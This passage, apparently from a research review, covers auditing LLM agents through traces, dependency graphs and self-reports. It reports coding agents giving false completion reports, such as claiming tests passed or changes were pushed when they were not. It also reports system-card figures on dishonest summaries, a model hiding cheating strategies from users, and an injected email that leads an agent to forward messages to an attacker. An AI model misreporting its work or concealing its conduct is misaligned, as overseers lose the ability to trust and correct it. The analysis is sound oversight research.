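Sometimes the trace and the workflow both show that the agent took an unusual branch, but not why. In the Venmo money request that El Yadouni and Li compiled, the agent found the recipient in the list of Venmo friends in two of the three runs and searched the phone's contacts in the third. The traces never showed what determined where it looked. The compiler left the choice to a model instead of guessing a rule, such as trying Venmo first and then the phone, because an automatic search of two address books for a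 bare first name could send a request to the wrong person.

El Yadouni and Li then tested the workflow by setting aside one of the three runs at a time. They limited the workflow to the branches the other two runs had used, executed it on the third, and checked the final state in seven ways. The workflow passed 15 of the 21 checks. It passed all seven whenever the remaining two runs included both ways of finding a recipient, the phone contacts and the friend list. When they set aside the run that had used the phone contacts, both remaining runs had used the friend list, where the new recipient did not appear. The workflow stopped, escalated the case and sent no request, so it passed only one check.

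This is the right way for a payment tool to fail, and much better than picking the closest name on the friend list. But the result depends on more than the compiler. El Yadouni and Li had no software to run compiled workflows, so they transcribed this one by hand, and they replaced the open choice with rules they wrote for this task. They describe the test as evidence that such a workflow can succeed on a run it was not built from, not as an estimate of how often it will.

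The most useful part of the study is the withdrawal of an earlier claim that the task required both branches. That claim seems obvious when two runs take one branch and a third takes the other. But when the workflow was executed with one branch at a time, searching the phone contacts worked in all three runs, so the friend list was never necessary, and searching the friend list worked in two. The first correction said that the friend list worked in only one run, because the test program had called the search without a search term or page number and had looked only at the first page of an unfiltered list.

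They conclude that traces show which path an agent took, but not which other paths would have worked. A branch in a workflow therefore doesn't prove that the task has two kinds of case. The agent may have had a good reason to look elsewhere, or it may have chosen more or less at random between two equally good options. To find out, someone has to try the other path, as El Yadouni and Li eventually did.

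In run 412, the payments agent might have skipped verification because the outside source was unavailable, because the payment was small, or because it had verified the same supplier an hour before. It might also have made a mistake. An auditor would respond differently to each explanation, but the order of the calls is the same whichever is true. The agent's written reasoning might help, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that most coding sessions contain none.

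A summariser could also do harm by guessing why run 412 skipped verification. That run differs from the other 999 in its date, amount, supplier and probably much else, and a rule based on any of these differences would fit all 1,000 runs. A branch labelled "small payments: skip verification" would look like company policy, even though it was a guess based on one run. Leaving the condition blank, as TraceCompiler does, is more honest and about as readable.

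Filtering makes this problem worse. As Mannhardt and colleagues point out, programs that look for the conditions behind a decision usually start from a finished process model and can examine only the branches it contains. If a filter has already removed a branch, these programs never look for its condition.

### Why rarity is a poor guide to importance

A frequency filter ranks behaviour by how often it occurs, but an auditor cares mostly about its consequences. Harmful actions are likely to be rare, so the filter would rank them low. Developers try to prevent dangerous operations, agents usually need them only in unusual situations, and a process that performed them all the time would probably not stay in use for long.

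Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a rough idea of how rarely coding agents run irreversible commands. Of 355,942 recorded actions, 1,148, or 0.3%, matched patterns for such commands. These included forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history; hard resets, which discard changes not yet saved to that history; and recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. A summary could cover the other 99.7% of actions perfectly and still omit all 1,148 of these.

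The figure shows how rare a potentially serious class of action is, not how often agents cause damage. Some matches are routine or harmless, such as deleting a folder of temporary files or force-pushing to a branch that nobody else uses. A list of command patterns can also miss irreversible actions that look different, such as sending an e-mail.

Rarity also depends on whether one counts actions or sessions. The corpus has 5,475 sessions with at least one tool call, so if no session had more than one of these commands, about one session in five would contain one. The commands are probably more concentrated than that, so the true share is probably lower. But something rare among actions can still be fairly common among sessions, and a developer who reviews whole sessions has more reason to look for these commands than the 0.3% suggests.

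Most rare behaviour is unimportant, though. The rare states that appeared only in SWE-agent's failed runs, for instance, came from quirks in how software parsed tool output. If a summary kept everything unusual, readers would struggle to find the change of bank details among hundreds of such quirks. That is a stronger reason to filter than how the diagram looks.

It is better to filter by consequence as well as by frequency. Leemans and colleagues suggest using the simplified model as a starting point for finding outliers, which works as long as the full log is still available. A developer could keep the readable map of common paths and attach a list of every action that moves money, deletes data or changes who receives a payment, including those that occurred once. For the payments agent, that list would include the change of bank details in run 873.

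It would not single out run 412, because the only consequential action in that run is a payment, and the agent made 1,000 of those. The problem in that run is a missing check. To find it, the auditor has to state a rule, for example that every payment must follow a verification of the account that receives it, and run a program that tests the rule on each trace. This takes very little computing and no sampling, and it would find both runs. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and a good way to do that is to look at the usual path on the map, which has a verification before every payment.

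## How links between steps are lost or invented

In run 873, the payments agent verified one account and paid another. The run still passes a simple check on order, because the agent verified the supplier before it paid. To notice the mismatch, an auditor has to know where the account number in the *pay* call came from, which the order of the calls does not show. Workflows show such connections as arrows, but the same arrow can stand for different relations.

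### Order, data and control

An arrow between two steps may mean only that one came after the other. It may also mean a data dependency, where the later step uses a value the earlier one produced, as *pay* uses the account number from the latest lookup. Or it may mean a control dependency, where an earlier result changes what the agent does next without supplying a value. For example, the answer from *verify* determines whether the payment should go ahead, but it doesn't appear in the *pay* call.

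*AgentArmor* (2025) describes a defence against malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. It classes the influence of something the agent has read as a control dependency if it affects which tool the agent calls, and as a data dependency if it affects the call's arguments.

Every trace records the order of its steps, but as Zhao (2026) points out in *GRADE*, no trace records what a step relied on. In Zhao's example, a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it, but the price changes before the confirmation. Every step ran in the right order, yet the run failed because the confirmation relied on the old price. A program that draws dependency arrows therefore has to infer them, and it can miss real links or add false ones.

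### An arrow only where a value proves it

TraceCompiler draws a data-dependency arrow from one call to a later one only if an argument of the later call holds a value that only the earlier call could have supplied. It must trace the value to the earlier call's output and rule out every other source: the user's request, fixed background information, the tool's default settings and the output of any other earlier call. If another source remains plausible, the compiler reports the link as "suspected" but doesn't use it to order the steps in the workflow. It stores the value, the presumed source and the ruled-out alternatives with each arrow so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

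The compiler checks every earlier call as a possible source, not just the preceding one. In one Venmo run, the agent used a password it had read nine calls earlier. A program that checked only neighbouring calls would have attributed the password to a documentation lookup in between. Ruling out sources other than earlier calls, such as the user, prevents the opposite mistake of inventing a link. If a user asks for three analyses of one text, the text appears in all three calls, and simple matching could chain them together even though the text came from the user each time and the calls are independent.

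The rule often leaves a link undecided. In the Venmo runs, El Yadouni and Li could list the recipients' e-mail addresses only as suspected links, because the exported traces did not contain the user's request, which might have included the addresses. Similarly, in an ordinary run of the payments agent, both lookups return the same account number, so the number in the *pay* call could have come from either. In run 873 the numbers differ, which rules out the first lookup, but the new number might also appear in the supplier's e-mail.

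An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent paid the account it had verified can compare the number that *verify* checked with the number that *pay* used, if the trace contains both. The auditor does not need to know where the number came from.

### What the test on 15,775 links measured

El Yadouni and Li tested the rule on 3,350 simulated travel conversations for which they already knew the true links. The reference plans for these conversations are executable code, which shows which call produced each variable. This gave 15,775 links. They then replaced each variable with an opaque token, so that a program could detect that two calls shared a value but not where the value had come from.

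Running a language model over all these conversations would have cost too much, so they wrote a simpler program to stand in for the compiler. For each token in a call's arguments, the program rules out every earlier call with the same token in its arguments, on the assumption that a call that uses a value cannot have produced it. It then picks the most recent remaining call. In the results below, precision (not the process-mining measure of the same name) is the share of proposed links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the method found.

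| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Link each call to the next one | 0.584 | 0.908 |
| Link each call to every later one | 0.231 | 0.998 |
| Link neighbouring calls that recur in at least 60% of similar traces | 0.617 | 0.842 |
| Value-based rule, most recent candidate | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Value-based rule, only if a single candidate remains | 1.000 | 0.071 |

From these figures, linking consecutive calls would produce roughly 24,500 arrows, about 10,200 of them false. The value-based rule would produce about 16,000 arrows, about 1,150 of them false, and would find slightly more of the real links. Repetition is not much better evidence of a link than order alone, since an agent can routinely make two unrelated calls in a row. Drawing an arrow only when there is a single candidate eliminates the false arrows but misses 93% of the real links.

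The comparison somewhat favors the value-based rule, because the program had access to the shared tokens and the order-based methods did not. El Yadouni and Li also tested which part of the rule produced the result. After the program had ruled out what it could, an average of 8.2 candidates remained for each token. Choosing among them at random instead of taking the most recent lowered precision to 0.403, and choosing the earliest lowered it to 0.146. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from choosing the most recent candidate. Because the program excluded so few candidates, the test provides little evidence about the value of ruling out other sources, which is the part of the rule that makes it strict.

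The perfect precision in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. The program never rules out the call that defines a variable, because that call never has the variable among its own arguments. If only one candidate remains, it must be the defining call.

The conversations also gave the program almost no chance to find a link where none existed. A token in an argument nearly always marked a real dependency, so the program could go wrong only by choosing the wrong source. Real traces contain many misleading matches, such as a customer number that the user typed and several tools then returned. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that properly testing whether the rule detects links would require such decoys, which they have not built.

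The language-model version of the compiler identified 248 of 250 links in one blind run. In both errors, it attributed a stored value to a sorting call that came shortly before, when the agent had stored the unsorted data, as one would expect if it relied on recency. El Yadouni and Li did not release the individual predictions, so nobody else can check this result.

El Yadouni and Li also report a precision of 0.993 on AppWorld, but that figure comes from a self-consistency check. AppWorld's logs mask the tokens that prove an agent has logged in to an app. To recover the tokens, they replayed the runs in the simulator and filled each gap, where possible, with a token from the same app's login. They then tested a rule that attributes each token to the most recent login to the same app. Both steps assume that a token comes from a login to the same app, so the rule was bound to agree with the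 filled-in tokens most of the time. All 563 links tested involved login tokens, which an auditor would seldom need to trace.

### Influence that leaves no copied value

Suppose the payments agent reads a policy that requires a manager's approval for payments above a certain amount, then asks a manager to approve such a payment. The request contains the supplier's name and the amount but nothing from the policy, so value matching finds no link between the two steps. The compiler may discard the first step because its output appears unused, just as it might discard the verification step, unless it detects that the policy informed a later decision.

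This argument is based on how the rule works and does not show how often compilers discard documents that mattered. Security researchers have studied the same gap because an attacker can exploit it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls an influence explicit if content from a source appears in a later call, even in paraphrase, and implicit if the source affects whether the agent makes the call, or which call it makes, but none of its content appears there. In one example, an e-mail announcing a new "policy" causes an agent to forward messages to an attacker, and the forwarded messages contain nothing from that e-mail.

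The NeuroTaint system looks for implicit influence by replacing a source with neutral content and asking a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint records a link. This takes much less computation than running the agent again, but the answer is a prediction, and the model also estimates its own confidence in it. NeuroTaint replaces only one source at a time, so if the agent read two documents and either would have been enough to prompt the call, NeuroTaint could miss the influence of both.

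Cai and colleagues tested the system on 400 scenarios they built, half of which contained some form of influence from an untrusted source. They chose that proportion, so the test can't show how common implicit influence is in ordinary work.

Asking what would have happened without a step can also make a useful check look unnecessary. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method for editing traces into training data. In this method, a language model is instructed to link two rounds of a run only if the later one would have been impossible or clearly wrong without the earlier one. The instructions exclude rounds that only confirm a fact the agent had already established. This is reasonable for training data, because the agent could have reached the same answer without the confirmation.

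By that standard, *verify* would probably have no link to *pay* in the 998 ordinary runs. Run 412 shows that the agent can pay without verifying, and if the bank details were correct, the payment would have been correct too. Almost any check that finds nothing wrong would fail the same test. An auditor could test more fairly whether the agent relied on the verification by running a copy of the agent in a simulated environment, changing the verification result to "no", and seeing whether the agent still pays.

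### How grouping steps invents links

A simplified graph can contain false arrows even if every arrow in the detailed version is correct. Suppose step A feeds B, and C feeds D, with no other connections. If a summariser merges B and C into one box, the graph becomes A → (B and C) → D, and D appears to depend on A.

Run 873 happens to have this structure. Its data dependencies form two separate chains:

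> first lookup → verify
>
> change details → second lookup → pay

The first lookup supplied the old bank details for verification. The agent then wrote new details to the record, and the second lookup returned them for the payment. A summariser might well decide that verifying and changing bank details are both supplier administration and merge them:

> first lookup → check and update supplier → second lookup → pay

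The new graph includes every step in order. But it appears to show that the details from the first lookup were checked before they were used in the payment, a conclusion an auditor must not draw about this run.

Database researchers described this problem long before LLM agents existed. They studied simplified "views" of scientific workflows, in which programs pass data from one processing step to the next. In *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009) call a view unsound if it does not preserve the data flow between the original steps, and warn that such a view can mislead anyone tracing where a result came from.

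*Automatic vs Manual Provenance Abstractions* (Alper, Belhajjame and Goble, 2016) describes a real text-mining workflow with 19 steps, which the experienced user who built it grouped into five boxes. One box, for extracting terms, takes in a list of sentences and produces several outputs. One of those outputs does not depend on the list, but a reader who sees only the box would assume that it does. The grouping was still reasonable, because it follows the main stages of the analysis, as most people would.

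One remedy is to split a misleading box into smaller ones. Liu, Davidson and Chen (2011), in *Generating sound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, studied how to do this while adding as few boxes as possible. They also studied how to build a sound view from scratch when a user has marked certain steps as relevant and wants at most one of them in each box. They proved that both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their faster algorithms find solutions that meet a weaker, local standard of optimality. The resulting view may have more boxes than necessary, but this is a minor drawback for an auditor because the view is still correct.

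Soundness is easy to test by checking whether, within each box, every step that receives data from outside leads to every step that sends data out. If so, each path through the box corresponds to a real one. The box "check and update supplier" fails this test because *verify* receives data from the first lookup but does not lead to *change details*.

Alper and colleagues compared the user's grouping with automatic ones. A method that merges minor steps into their neighbours produced five boxes that matched the user's five, but it does not guarantee soundness. A system called ZOOM guarantees soundness for the steps a user marks as significant and for the workflow's own inputs and outputs, but it needed seven boxes. The two additional boxes contained no significant step and only kept the flow of data correct. Adding two boxes seems well worth it for arrows that a reader can trust, though this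 is one workflow, and ZOOM's views can contain circular dependencies that the original did not have.

Another method in the comparison removes minor steps and joins their neighbours with a direct arrow. If A feeds B and B feeds C, removing B leaves A → C. This keeps every dependency between the remaining steps and invents none. If a summariser deletes B's arrows along with B, A and C look unrelated. The direct arrow should probably look different from the others, so that readers know a step was removed.

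None of these methods helps if the detailed graph is already wrong. The designer of a scientific workflow usually specifies the links between steps, but for an agent's trace, another program has to reconstruct them.

### Rebuilding the graph from a trace

*AgentTrails* describes a system that starts with exact matches. It extracts identifying strings such as file names, web addresses and record numbers from each result, and draws an arrow when a later call refers to one of them. If $K(e_j)$ is the set of identifying strings for an item $e_j$ that call $j$ produced, the item is linked to a later call $a_i$ when

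$$K(e_j) \cap \mathrm{refs}(a_i) \neq \emptyset, \quad j < i$$

where $\mathrm{refs}(a_i)$ is the set of strings to which the call's arguments refer. Unlike TraceCompiler's rule, this one does not require the program to exclude other sources. Suppose a user asks an agent to open `budget.csv`, and the agent lists the folder before opening the file. The name appears in the listing, so AgentTrails would presumably link the two calls, although the agent already had the name from the user.

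AgentTrails then looks for weaker evidence, such as a search term or column name that appears in both an earlier result and a later call. It stores these matches as candidates, and a language model uses them to propose changes to the graph. Ordinary code accepts a change only if it refers to existing steps, respects the order of events and fits the graph's format. As with Trace2Flow's checks, a false link can still pass. But AgentTrails keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's edits distinguishable, so a cautious reader can rely on the exact matches alone.

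The system can also combine several runs into one graph by merging steps that have similar tools, inputs and positions. As with a state model, the graph can then contain a path that no single run took. For example, if A fed B in one run and B fed D in another, the graph can show a path from A through B to D. AgentTrails records which traces support each arrow, so a reader can detect a false path by checking whether any single trace supports all of it. The visible counts are not enough, because each arrow on a false path comes from at least one real run.

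*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of a scientific research agent's work while the agent is still running. The agent reports each completed subtask to a separate language model called the monitor. The monitor turns the report into a box in the graph and decides which earlier boxes it depends on. Code then checks that those boxes exist and that the graph contains no circular dependencies. Once a box is in the graph, the system does not change it.

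Five experts tried the system on seven research tasks and judged 120 of its 125 arrows correct, or 96%. This figure covers only the arrows the system drew, so missing arrows probably did not lower it, and Gao and colleagues did find some missing. The monitor sometimes failed to link preparatory work to the experiments that depended on it, or to connect every experiment to the final report. More misleadingly, when the agent started a new line of work late in a long run, the monitor sometimes attached it to the last box of the previous line, which made two independent experiments look like successive stages of one. Recency worked well in El Yadouni and Li's test, but it is a bad guide to links when an agent changes direction.

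The graph also depends on what the agent chooses to report. Gao and colleagues found that late reports usually caused only a delay, because the agent tended to catch up in its next message. But a step that the agent never reports doesn't appear in the graph. The agent's instructions also tell it not to record planning, debugging or exploratory work, so many failed attempts are missing by design. The monitor can also misread an ambiguous report, and Gao and colleagues list invented structure among the system's limitations. The graph is therefore closer to the agent's own account, drawn as a diagram, than to a reconstruction from the log, and an auditor would want to compare it with the tool calls.

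### Why a useful graph may still have the wrong arrows

AgentTrails says that the field lacks benchmarks with known dependencies for testing such graphs. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey, since none of the benchmarks they catalogued covers the complete chain from an agent's sources to its final output. Without known dependencies to check against, a developer may be tempted to judge a graph by how useful it is, for example in predicting which runs will fail.

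Zhao's experiments show why that is risky. Zhao reconstructed the dependencies in six collections of agent runs, mostly by linking steps that used the same file, database record or web resource. In three of the six, adding a few measures of the dependency graph's shape, such as the length of its longest chain, improved the prediction of failure over a simple model that used only the size of each run. Zhao then made fake graphs in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones.

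The counterfeit graphs predicted failure about as well as the real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average difference across the six collections was 0.0003, in favour of the counterfeits. In three collections, a plain chain linking each step to the one before it did better than the reconstructed dependencies. Two of the four measures of shape could not change when the arrows moved, so the test might have missed a real advantage. But it shows that a graph can help predict failures even when many of its arrows are wrong.

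The reconstructed graphs were not a reliable answer key either. Zhao grades each arrow as observed in the trace, declared through additional logging, or inferred from a stated assumption. All the arrows in these experiments counted as observed, but an observed arrow shows only that two steps used the same resource. In tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the trace does not show which database reads informed a given change, so Zhao linked each important change to every earlier read.

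To check whether the arrows are right, someone has to read traces and mark the true links by hand. The AgentTrails team has so far marked 234 links in ten traces.

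## When the agent writes its own report

Most developers read their agent's closing message and never see a graph of what it did. The model that did the work also writes this message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these self-reports with the recorded actions in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Claude Code accounts for about 83% of the sessions. They found that a report refers to about one action in eleven, but this figure depends heavily on how they measured coverage.

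### Plan, log and report on one scale

To compare prose with tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted each session's plan, log and report into sequences of action types. The plan consisted of everything the agent said it would do, in its messages or in a task list. The six types were reading, writing, executing commands, fetching from a network, orchestrating (managing task lists and sub-agents) and other. The researchers assigned each tool call a type based on its name and command. For plans and reports, they used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split the text into single intentions or claims, then assigned each one a type using a list of word cues.

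Omission, as before, is the share of logged actions to which no claim refers. Divergence is the share of the plan $P$ that does not appear in the log $L$ in the planned order:

$$\mathrm{Div} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

LCS stands for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of action types that occurs in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. Repair measures whether the report $R$ fits the plan better than it fits the log:

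$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan, as if it had smoothed over the agent's departure from it.

Suppose the payments agent had announced four steps before run 412: look up the supplier, verify the bank details, look up the supplier again and pay. It only looked up the supplier and paid, so two of the four planned steps are in the log and divergence is 0.5. If the agent then reported that it had verified the details and paid, both claims would fit the plan but only one would fit the log, giving a repair score of 0.5. A report that it had looked up the supplier and paid would fit the plan and the log equally and score zero.

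The example works because it keeps the tool names. If it used only six types instead, looking up and verifying might both count as reading, and the false report would also score zero.

### What the reports contained

Across 5,115 sessions, reports referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average, and to 5.1% in the median session. About 63% of the claims described an action, 32% an outcome such as a fixed bug, and 5% something the agent had not done.

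In a second test, the same small model received only the report and listed the action types it implied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the list that was right with the share of the log that the list captured. The mean was 0.202 and the median 0.143. They call this recoverability, but it tests only whether a reader can rebuild the counts of each type of action, not whether the reader can answer a question about the work.

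Among the 2,646 sessions with a plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. That figure could be too low, because a step counted as abandoned only if the agent never took an action of that type. If an agent planned to run the tests but ran some other command instead, the step would not count as abandoned. The figure could instead be too high, because some extracted steps were never part of the agent's plan and could have been counted as abandoned. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 extracted plan steps by hand, they found 33 that the agent had never stated.

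The individual cases are more worrying than the averages. In one report, the agent claimed "All tests pass," but it had not run any tests. The log contained twelve actions, and every command among them only searched the test files for text. In another report, the agent claimed "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local," but the log contained only file reads, three edits and two commands that display the state of the project. A developer who believed this report would think colleagues could already see the changes.

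### How much of the result is length

Each claim can match at most one action, so an agent that truthfully reported updating twelve files in one claim would be scored as reporting one edit and omitting eleven. The median report made four claims and the median session had 59 actions, so a typical report could cover no more than about 4/59, or 6.8%, of the log. The median coverage of 5.1% is about three quarters of that limit. This comparison is rough because the median report and the median log need not come from the same session.

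The reconstruction score has a similar ceiling. If a reader correctly lists four actions out of 59 and nothing else, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 59} \approx 0.13$$

The median score was slightly above this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich noticed the same problem elsewhere in their study. They chose the repair index above over a symmetric version, partly because a report of four claims could score at most about 0.13 on the symmetric version against a log of 59 actions, however accurate it was. F1 has exactly the same form as that symmetric version. A reader who ignored the report and guessed sixty actions in the usual proportions would very probably have scored higher than the model that read it.

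The two headline figures therefore partly measure how short the reports are, and nobody would want the reports to be much longer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a complete report would be as long as the log and say that the interesting question is what the shortening leaves out. Their averages can't be used to answer that question because they give every action the same weight. The study does not give the number of potentially irreversible commands, out of 1,148 in the collection, that appeared in the agents' reports, which would be more informative. One could also compare each self-report with a report of the same length by someone who had read the log.

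According to the abstract, neither coverage nor reconstruction depended on whether a session later needed human correction. But in the body of the paper, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about one action in a session of 59, so a reader could not use it to spot bad work. For reconstruction, the paper finds no relationship between scores and divergence from the plan, which is a different question from whether the session later needed correction.

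### Do reports drift towards the plan?

In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score, so most reports did not resemble the plan more than the log. But the score tended to rise with divergence, with a Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the sessions, of 0.548. In a regression, the repair score rose by 0.771 as divergence went from 0 to 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back towards those plans.

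Some of this correlation comes from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in the log in order, so any series the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. Repair then cannot be positive, whatever the agent wrote. The study's negative median at zero divergence is therefore weak evidence that those reports followed the agent's actions.

The same reasoning gives a limit at every level of divergence. A total of $|P| \times \mathrm{Div}$ planned steps are missing from the log. Take the longest series that the report shares with the plan and delete any missing steps from it, and what remains must also be in the log. The report can therefore match at most that many more steps in the plan than in the log:

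$$\mathrm{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\mathrm{Div}$$

With the median plan of six steps and the median report of four claims, repair can't exceed 0.15 when divergence is 0.1, but it can take any value up to its maximum of 1 when divergence is two thirds or more. This limit would apply even to reports unrelated to the agent's work, so some positive correlation between divergence and repair is likely regardless of how agents write.

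Sorting errors could also make reports seem to match the plan more closely than they match the log. Word cues determined the types for plans and reports, while tool names and commands determined those for the log. Suppose the cues classed "check that the tests pass" as reading, but the log recorded the test run as executing a command. An agent that followed its plan exactly would then appear to have departed from it, and its accurate report would appear to repeat the plan instead of describing the work.

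When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of all three sequences, the coefficient fell only from 0.771 to 0.731, so long plans or short reports are unlikely to explain the result. But the controls do not remove the limit above or the errors that plans and reports share, because neither is simply a matter of length.

A better test would pair each session's plan and log with a report from a different session of similar length and calculate the correlation again. Any remaining correlation could not come from how an agent describes its own departures from a plan. Zhao used the same idea to test dependency graphs against counterfeits. The drift is a plausible hypothesis because the plan is often in the text the model reads when it writes the report, but without such a test, 0.548 is not a measure of the drift's strength.

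### A lenient judge and a stricter one

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first matched claims to actions with simple rules, which worked when a claim named a file or command. A language model judged most of the rest, about 53% of all claims. To check the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support in the log for 67% of these claims, but the human coder found support for only 36%.

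The two agreed on 56% of the claims. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human rejected 37 of the 66 claims that the model accepted, and accepted only 7 that the model rejected. The sample was spread across the model's verdict categories, so these percentages do not describe the whole collection.

The researchers report this failure alongside the check that passed, and they draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. They also argue that the model's leniency makes their omission figure conservative, because accepting too many matches can only make coverage look higher. That is correct for this source of error, but the rule of one action per claim makes coverage look lower, and the study does not show which effect is larger.

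Claims are often only partly supported, which may explain some of the leniency. When an earlier round allowed "partial" as an answer, people chose it in 77% of their judgements. For "All tests pass", the log contains commands involving test files, so a model that looks for something related will find it.

Models can do better than this. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a checker for reports from the same collection. It used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and guidance based on the kinds of false claim they had found. The checker caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The instructions and procedure therefore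 seem to matter a great deal, although the comparison doesn't show which part of them helped.

The checker still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some of its false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file that the command normally creates. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the checker flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues also warn that their human annotations and the checker could share some errors.

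### How often reports are wrong

One researcher compared 435 reports with the preceding messages and tool calls, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained more than one. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the record established, but not solely because a test was absent.

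That rule makes the standard more lenient to the agent than one that requires a logged action behind every claim. The checker's published scores imply that roughly a fifth of the claims it was tested on were unfaithful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model, despite its leniency, classified 35.3% of claims in the same collection as unsupported. Much of the gap probably comes from the different standards, so anyone who quotes an error rate for self-reports should say which standard it uses. Yang and colleagues describe their error rate as a result for the sampled reports, not an estimate for the whole collection.

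Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, often when the agent had done some real work. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. In another, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy," based on a health check of the previous version.

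A checker that looks only for the right kind of action would approve both reports, since the logs contain a push and a health check. It also has to compare what each action was applied to. The payments agent's run 873 has the same problem, because a report that the agent verified the bank details and paid would be true of two different accounts.

These 339 cases came to light because a user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it, so subtler falsehoods are probably underrepresented. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also relied on users to notice problems. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including those in a version of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of these episodes. Because this figure is a share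 of complaints, it is weak evidence of how many reports are false, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

Tang and colleagues also report that the share of episodes featuring inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of complaints per user message fell over the same period, so this does not mean that agents misreported more often. Part of the growth may come from a shift towards command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks. Command-line sessions became more common towards the end of the period, and inaccurate reports featured in 26.66% of episodes in these tools, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Within each group, the trend was upward but not statistically significant.

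### What the laboratories measured

AI developers have more data than outside researchers, including training records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports results from an automated classifier that flags training episodes in which the model's final self-report contradicts what it did. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%.

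The rate for Mythos 5.1 is about two hundred times lower than the 37% in Yang and colleagues' sample, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so a claim that a plugin "should start normally" after a limited test would probably pass. Anthropic's episodes are also training tasks rather than developers' own projects. Anthropic's figures are more useful for comparing its own models, which show a real improvement.

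The same model can look honest or dishonest depending on which situations the test includes. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, although the September classifier flagged only 0.46% of that model's training episodes. The rate of dishonest summaries was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. An auditor investigating a failure should give more weight to the rates for sessions that went wrong than to an average over all sessions.

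OpenAI's published rate covers more than false reporting. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a figure from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026): in about 0.25% of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's employees, or one in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that users would be likely to object to strongly. This includes making up research results and uploading sensitive data to a service without approval, so the figure doesn't show how often the model reports falsely.

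### Telling error from concealment

A report can leave out most of a run simply because it is short. An auditor can find the omissions by comparing the report with the log, but to call them a fault, the auditor must also show that the reader needed the missing information. Xu and colleagues look for such gaps in their question-based study. A report that covers 5.1% of a run can still be good if the other 95% consists of file reads and repeated searches.

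Showing that a report is wrong requires evidence that a claim conflicts with the record or goes beyond it. To explain the error, someone also has to reconstruct what the model could read when it wrote the report. In the session with the misdirected push, the model could read a success message and drew too strong a conclusion from it. After compaction, a failed test may appear only in a summary, or not at all, and the model could then report success without any contrary evidence in its input. Of the cause labels that Tang and colleagues gave to inaccurate self-reports, 48.17% marked the cause as impossible to determine from the conversation.

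Deliberate concealment is harder to prove. It requires evidence that the model had identified the truth and then told the user something different, preferably with an experiment showing that its account changes when it has nothing to gain from hiding the truth. The model's reasoning text can provide the first kind of evidence. The news site Forkast reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol described a strategy as cheating in its reasoning, it often played down or left out that strategy in its messages to users.

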